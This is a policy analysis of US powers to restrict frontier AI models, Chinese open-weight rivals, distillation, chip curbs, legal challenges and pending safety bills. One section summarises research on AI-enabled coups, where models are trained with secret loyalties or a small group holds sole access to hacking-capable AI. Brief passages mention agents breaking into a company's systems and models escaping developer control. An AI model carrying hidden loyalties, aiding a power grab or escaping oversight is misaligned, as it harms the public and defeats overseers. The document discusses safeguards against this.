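The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test it had never published. But the private tests may overstate the gap a little, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts whose faults can lower the scores.

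A single ranking can be badly misleading. Moonshot, another Beijing developer, released Kimi K3 in July, 37 days after Fable 5, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. K3 beat Fable 5 at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 could not fully exploit any of 41 browser flaws, while the best American models fully exploited 20 on average.

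The figures in the table are also backward-looking. They show how old the matching closed model is, but an official who wants to withhold a new model needs to know how long rivals will take to match it. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points on its index, and its trend data show the best models gaining about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an open-weight developer would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. The backward-looking figure is only four months, presumably because closed models improved unusually fast in early 2026.

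### Test scores and real attacks

None of these numbers measures how useful a model is to an attacker. In one test by UK AISI and CAISI, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times with K3 has a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single try with one of those American models. But the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert them.

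An attacker's own skill and software can also make up for a weaker model. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used a model anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks this autumn. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Withholding the newest American model would not have prevented either operation.

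### What a gap of three or twelve months would change

Suppose Washington withholds a new model from all foreigners until an open-weight model matches it. In this example, which uses invented figures, the order prevents a hostile intelligence service from doing $100 million of damage a month. Allied defenders and domestic companies lose $40 million a month, and customers who leave for good add a one-off loss of $300 million. If the open-weight model takes *G* months to catch up, the net benefit in millions of dollars is (100 − 40) × *G* − 300, so the order breaks even at five months.

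The middle column of the table uses Barry's estimate for hacking skills.

| Order | 3-month gap | 6.5-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Excludes all foreigners | −$120 million | +$90 million | +$420 million |
| The same, but the rival still does half the damage through borrowed accounts | −$270 million | −$235 million | −$180 million |
| Exempts allied defenders, which cuts the losses to $10 million a month and $100 million once | +$170 million | +$485 million | +$980 million |

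A full exclusion produces a loss if the gap is three months and a large gain if it is twelve. But if the rival can borrow accounts, the order isn't worthwhile even with a twelve-month gap. Exempting allied defenders makes it worthwhile at all three gaps, because they can repair their systems before attackers catch up. Other assumptions would move the break-even point, but a shorter gap always leaves less time to recover a one-off loss.

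Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, provides a rough check on how long such a head start lasts. Anthropic limited it to selected defenders on 7 April 2026 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). Five months later, in September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The substitute came sooner than Anthropic's researchers had predicted in May, when they expected such models to be widely available in another six to twelve months (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). Barry's estimate, however, implies that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up.

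Defenders lose some of the benefit of those months if repairs reach users slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Work that doesn't need the newest model

Many jobs don't require a frontier model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints may not notice if the model is six or even twelve months behind the frontier.

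Some military work also doesn't require the newest models. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones. It says they can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although energy use and slow responses have kept armed forces from using them widely. Denying China the newest American model would therefore do little to stop its army from using AI to sort reports.

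The case for needing the newest model is stronger in cyberdefence, but the substitutes are better at some parts of it than others. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. On a test of exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, so losing Mythos 5 may hurt a hospital less than it would hurt an attacker.

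Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, who thinks the same systems could stop millions of attacks. The AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

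Open-weight models are free to download but can be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Storing them at 8 bits each takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, or at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, running those chips all year would cost about $613,000. A ministry could pay that, but a small hospital would need a smaller model or a local company that hosts one for many customers.

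Governments that replace American models with Chinese ones also take on new risks. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. It adds that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committee also notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, copies already downloaded would keep working, but their users might not get the next version.

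An American open-weight model would be just as hard for Washington to switch off once a customer had a copy, but quality is a problem. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025 scores 141, Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 scores 152 and the closed GPT-5.5 scores 158. The American company Thinking Machines released a larger open-weight model, Inkling, in July, but the House committees still concluded in November that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance.

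### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers legitimately use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over developers who collect a competitor's answers in violation of that competitor's terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had harvested answers from American models, and it attributes much of China's apparent progress to the practice.

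That conclusion is hard to test. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Copied answers on that scale can't replace most of a model's training, but they could help a lot in post-training, the later stage when a model learns from far fewer examples how to work through problems.

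The accusations also vary in quality. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the simplest explanation for Z.ai's progress is that the company is very good at its job, having worked on these models longer than almost anyone. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, in a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). But a developer would probably use answers copied from another model at that stage, so the statement doesn't settle whether Z.ai did. Critics of the American companies add that those companies also trained on other people's writing without permission.

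The best evidence that distillation matters is a reported delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation. But on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Blocking distillation may slow one project while encouraging a developer to find a more efficient method.

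### Losing rented chips

The November rule on rented computing power threatens another resource these developers use. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

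Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve would leave it three months further behind the best closed models on average, if each new model is still as close to them on release as it would have been otherwise. Between releases, Moonshot falls a month further behind every month, which adds three months to its average lag with six months between releases and six months with twelve. The gap for open-weight models in general might grow less, because users could switch to a newer model from Z.ai or DeepSeek. But the rule may slow those companies too, and a source told Reuters that it could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

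Moonshot's estimate is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it assumes a complete loss of access. The rule allows smaller rentals and gives existing providers until February to get a licence, so its effect on model releases won't be clear for months. Even then, the effect will be hard to isolate, because Chinese developers are losing chips and access to American models' answers at the same time, as The Information reported in *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*.

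### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. A Chinese developer that can't get Nvidia chips has to buy local ones and adapt its software to them. The local chipmaker gets money and learns what to fix. Until November, developers like Moonshot could avoid this by renting Nvidia chips abroad, so the new rule may give them more reason to buy Chinese chips than the original export ban did.

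But extra demand produces extra chips only if factories can make them, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that Chinese factories need. If those factories already sell every advanced chip they can produce, another customer changes who gets them without increasing the supply. China was subsidising its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, so not all of its progress since then is a response to them.

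Chinese chips are already usable substitutes for some work. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it began shipping in volume in 2025, can perform roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about four-fifths as many as an H100 and a third as many as a B200. Peak speed doesn't account for memory, reliability or software, which can matter as much in a long training run. RUSI says Chinese companies are catching up in chips but gives no figures. Moonshot expects a much longer wait, which suggests that domestic chips can't yet replace what it rents, either because they aren't good enough or because it can't get enough of them.

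The controls may therefore slow Chinese AI now and strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. Nobody has shown how large the second effect is, because that would require knowing how quickly the chip industry would have grown without the controls.

### Brief suspensions and lasting denial

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, or about 9% of a 6.5-month gap. A rival that lost access on 12 June could try again in July, so the order's main security benefit came from the new classifier that Anthropic trained during the suspension. Substitutes barely matter over such a short period, because a bank may need more than 18 days to test one.

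Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the fifth day of the suspension. The model scored 21% on CAISI's test of exploiting flaws, against 57% for Mythos Preview, so SecureWorld's *Alert* was premature in taking the release as an early sign that restricting Mythos doesn't slow adversaries down. SecureWorld also reports an argument that holds up better, from Niels Provos, a security researcher, and Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls. They argue that restricting American models doesn't slow the spread of these abilities without a plan for when adversaries build open equivalents.

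A lasting denial of access can keep a rival behind for years, because each new closed model reopens the gap. It also keeps excluded allies behind for just as long and gives them time to move their work elsewhere. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers. Such customers give Chinese developers revenue and practical experience, which could help them narrow the gap that made the denial worthwhile.

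## Legal checks on these powers and the bills before Congress

If a government cuts off a model by mistake, the damage grows every week the order lasts, so it matters who can end it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, judged whether Anthropic had done enough and then lifted the restrictions, all without needing court approval. The table compares that power with the other American powers over chips, clouds and models.

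| Power | Who can use it | How quickly | Must the reasons be public? | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce Department | On receipt | No | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Export rule, such as the one on rented chips | Commerce Department | On publication | Yes | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | On publication | Briefly | The same committee; courts, on narrow grounds |
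| Voluntary review before release | NSA director, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days of access | No, the record is classified | The order names nobody |
| Rated order | Defense Department and other authorised agencies | Supplier has 10 or 15 working days to answer | No | BIS; courts |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Defense Secretary | After a written finding and notice to Congress | No | District courts |
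| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Head of an agency | At once if urgent; otherwise the supplier gets 30 days to reply | No | D.C. Circuit |
| Sanctions | President or Treasury | On publication | Partly | District courts |
| CLOUD Act demand for messages | Prosecutor | Once a judge signs a warrant | No | The judge, in advance |

Only the warrant needs a judge's approval beforehand. In most other cases the supplier has to comply while its challenge is pending, and the challenge may fail. CCIA notes that the D.C. Circuit invoked "more deference" on national security when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence work.

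### Suing over an export control

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge can cancel the decision if the agency ignored important evidence, gave no sensible reason or skipped a required step. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars such suits for most export control decisions. This exemption has a reasonable purpose, since judges often can't assess secret intelligence and an exporter could ship sensitive goods before a case was decided.

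If Anthropic had sued in June, a judge therefore probably couldn't have considered whether Amazon's bypass was serious enough to justify the letter. Anthropic could have lost even if it had proved that weaker models gave the same results.

Anthropic could have argued instead that the department did something Congress had clearly forbidden. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this argument after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour, saying the 2018 Act didn't allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the listing because the company hadn't shown that BIS had broken a clear and mandatory limit. The Supreme Court wrote in 2025 that a claim of this kind is "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Anthropic's argument would have been somewhat stronger than Esquel's, because Lutnick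 had applied a regulation about certain countries to the whole world.

Constitutional claims are more promising. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to bar courts from hearing such claims, and the 2018 Act doesn't mention them.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes their property. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic had about four hours of phone calls before it received its letter. The government could reply that in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, an argument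 courts often accept. Even if Anthropic won, it might get only a better explanation of the same order.

Free speech claims depend on who brings them:

- **The developer** could say that a model's answers reflect its own choices about what to express. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled, in a dispute over export controls on encryption, that source code counts as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the government can still regulate code for what it does, and exploiting software flaws is something code does.
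- **American users** have a right to receive information, even from abroad. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing for foreign communist mail. In June the government could have answered that Anthropic, and not the letter, cut off Americans.
- **Foreign users abroad** have almost no claim, since the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside the country have no First Amendment rights.

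The Supreme Court also gives security arguments a lot of weight in such cases. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, although about 170 million Americans used it. But Congress had debated and passed that law, and a judge might defer less to a letter that one department wrote in a day. If the developer has evidence that officials wanted to punish it for its criticism, its best claim is probably retaliation, because Anthropic won on that claim in San Francisco.

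A company can also disobey an order and defend itself later. BIS has to hold a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and a criminal case goes to a jury. But each wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so few managers would test a doubtful order this way.

HSF Kramer suggests that companies may get faster and better results from negotiation than from litigation. That is sensible advice for any one company, and Anthropic did get its models back in 18 days. But if every company follows it, courts will never rule on the limits of the power.

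### What one group could do with the strongest models

These lawsuits concern a company's losses. A more serious danger is that an official could keep the best models for the government and use them against opponents.

A coup has always needed people such as soldiers to occupy buildings and clerks to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace enough of these people for a small group to take power. They describe three ways this could become possible. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey him rather than the law. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions later use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

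American officials already have the means to give the executive branch sole access to a new model, at least for a while. If a president wanted to do this, the Commerce Department could send the developer a letter barring it from serving foreigners, and the developer might shut the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon could keep using a copy that the developer can't see or change. If the developer protested, the Pentagon could exclude it from defence work. Something like each of these steps happened in 2026, though not as part of any such plan.

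Misuse short of a coup could include using a model like Mythos 5 to look for flaws in an opposition party's email server, or a cheaper model to search donors' purchase records for embarrassing details.

Competition limits the danger for now. Several American companies have models of similar strength, and open-weight models are a few months behind. A monopoly on one model therefore wouldn't last long, though it could last through an election campaign.

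Companies could abuse the same abilities, and voters can't remove their managers. A chief executive may already have access to an unreleased model stronger than any a minister can use. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that social media showed what happens when technology companies regulate themselves. The same model is more dangerous in a president's hands, because a company has no police force or army and the state can prosecute its managers. But the state can punish only the abuses it discovers, and a company can keep a model secret more easily than a government department can hide one from its own contractors.

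### Sharing access and keeping records

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want several institutions to have access to powerful AI systems, so that no institution has sole access. Congress and the courts could have the same model that the president's lawyers use. If those lawyers used it to produce a 400-page defence of an emergency decree overnight, congressional staff could use it to check their arguments by the next afternoon. Congress wouldn't need a model that writes working exploits, but some of its staff would need clearance to see how the agencies use one.

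Logs of what officials ask a model to do could reveal and deter misuse, if the officials can't edit them. Anthropic can't read the monitoring records on the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so someone in government has to. The department's inspector general would be the usual choice, but President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, which is a reason to give a second copy of the logs to an office that answers to Congress.

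Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties, but these are hard to find by questioning a model because a well-hidden one might appear only in rare circumstances. Auditors would also need the training data and records of who changed the model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors can check the companies but may not see what an agency does with its copy of a model.

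Published criteria for restricting a model would let outsiders compare cases. If officials withdrew one company's model over a narrow bypass but allowed a rival to keep selling a model with the same fault, they would have to explain the difference.

A model could also refuse to help with an unlawful seizure of power. This safeguard is appealing because it would work even if every human watchdog had lost their job, but it conflicts with the government's recent position on contracts. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 supply-chain law, a supplier that builds in refusals may count as manipulating its product. A contract for "all lawful uses" doesn't cover a coup, but the officials ordering one would say their orders were lawful, and the model would have to assess whether that was true. Congress could reduce the conflict by writing the refusals into law, so that they no longer depended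 on a company's policy.

### Regulation, compulsion, part-ownership and nationalisation

Under regulation, a company keeps its property and makes its own decisions within public rules. Under compulsion, the government orders it to do something specific, such as fill a rated order for chips. Part-ownership makes the government a shareholder. In August 2025, it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already awarded, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Nationalisation would transfer the whole company, or at least its models and laboratories, to the state.

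A president can't nationalise a laboratory by decree. President Truman tried to take over the steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court stopped him in 1952 because Congress hadn't authorised it. Congress would have to pass a law, and the Fifth Amendment would require fair payment for a company such as OpenAI, which investors valued at $500 billion in October 2025. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have officials draw up options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", according to the text on congress.wiki. The officials would have 360 days after the bill became law to send Congress a detailed plan for oversight.

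The main argument for closer state control is that a company may release or use a dangerous model because a competitor is about to. A single public project could slow down without losing customers. It could also guard its model weights as the government guards nuclear secrets, and its managers would answer to elected officials. National laboratories such as Los Alamos, which contractors run for the government, are a precedent.

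A public monopoly, however, would give the executive the sole access that makes a coup easier. There would be no separate company to object, and engineers who dislike the government could leave. Allies would have even less reason to trust a model that belonged to the US government. The race might also continue, with China as the competitor.

Part-ownership seems the least useful of the four for security. A 10% stake gives officials little control over what a laboratory builds but gives them a financial reason to treat it leniently. Regulation that includes the power to stop dangerous models could address much of the safety problem without giving the president his own model, if courts can enforce limits on that power. The bills differ most on those limits.

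### What the bills would let the government block

The three bills in Hashim and colleagues' title are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a fourth bill, a draft that Anthropic has circulated. None of the four proposals is law.

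| Proposal | What the government could block | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Development, release or internal use | An imminent risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | No danger; the developer must get approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release; growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
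| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed limits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps someone develop or release a weapon in a way not otherwise publicly available, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

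The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgment. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for ignoring an order could reach $10 million a day for each violation.

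*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) would also allow orders narrower than the June shutdown. The secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model, and would have to state what would end the restriction. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, so the government could still act as quickly as it did with Fable 5.

Based on the public facts, Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would have fallen far short of this test's 50-death threshold. But the July text makes its procedure exclusive only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary who gave another reason, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, could argue that the export power still applied. Lutnick gave that reason in his letter, so Congress would need to close this gap to prevent a repeat.

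The July text uses the same threshold as the repealed control on model weights, 10²⁶ operations, so it could also miss dangerous models trained with less computation. The regulator may raise the threshold but not lower it. The July text would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, but Trahan's later revision allows such rules where state law is stronger. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version.

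Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the regulator approved it, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A statute would at least give developers a law to cite when officials delay. But requiring approval before release wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Fable 5 dispute, because the government had reportedly already approved that model when it was released.

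The draft **SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even the companies' own staff could use them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work, a requirement that might amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against other people.

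In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill's sponsors promise emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger." That wording is looser than a threshold based on the number of deaths, so an official could use the power sooner, rightly or wrongly. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would wait 18 months, by which time the models that worried Congress would be several generations old.

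Anthropic's draft bill sets thresholds for deaths and damage close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but The Next Web reported in October that the government would have to prove the danger to a court before it could block a model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Commerce would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Requiring a court hearing would protect developers from a letter like the one Anthropic received, so the company has an obvious interest in it. A hearing would also delay action in a real emergency, unless judges could act within hours. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

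The proposals also differ on who should test the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator would license them, but the largest developers would choose their own, and nobody could sue one over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would only have to register, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a plan by OpenAI, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Without enough staff to keep up with every release, however, government testers would either delay good models or approve bad ones.

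Other proposals would give different people the power to stop models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. Unlike the three main bills, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. If Congress passed several of these proposals without reconciling them, two departments could have separate powers to stop the same model.

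Congress has little time to pass any of these bills this year. The House sent the original FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December. Pending bills will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass.
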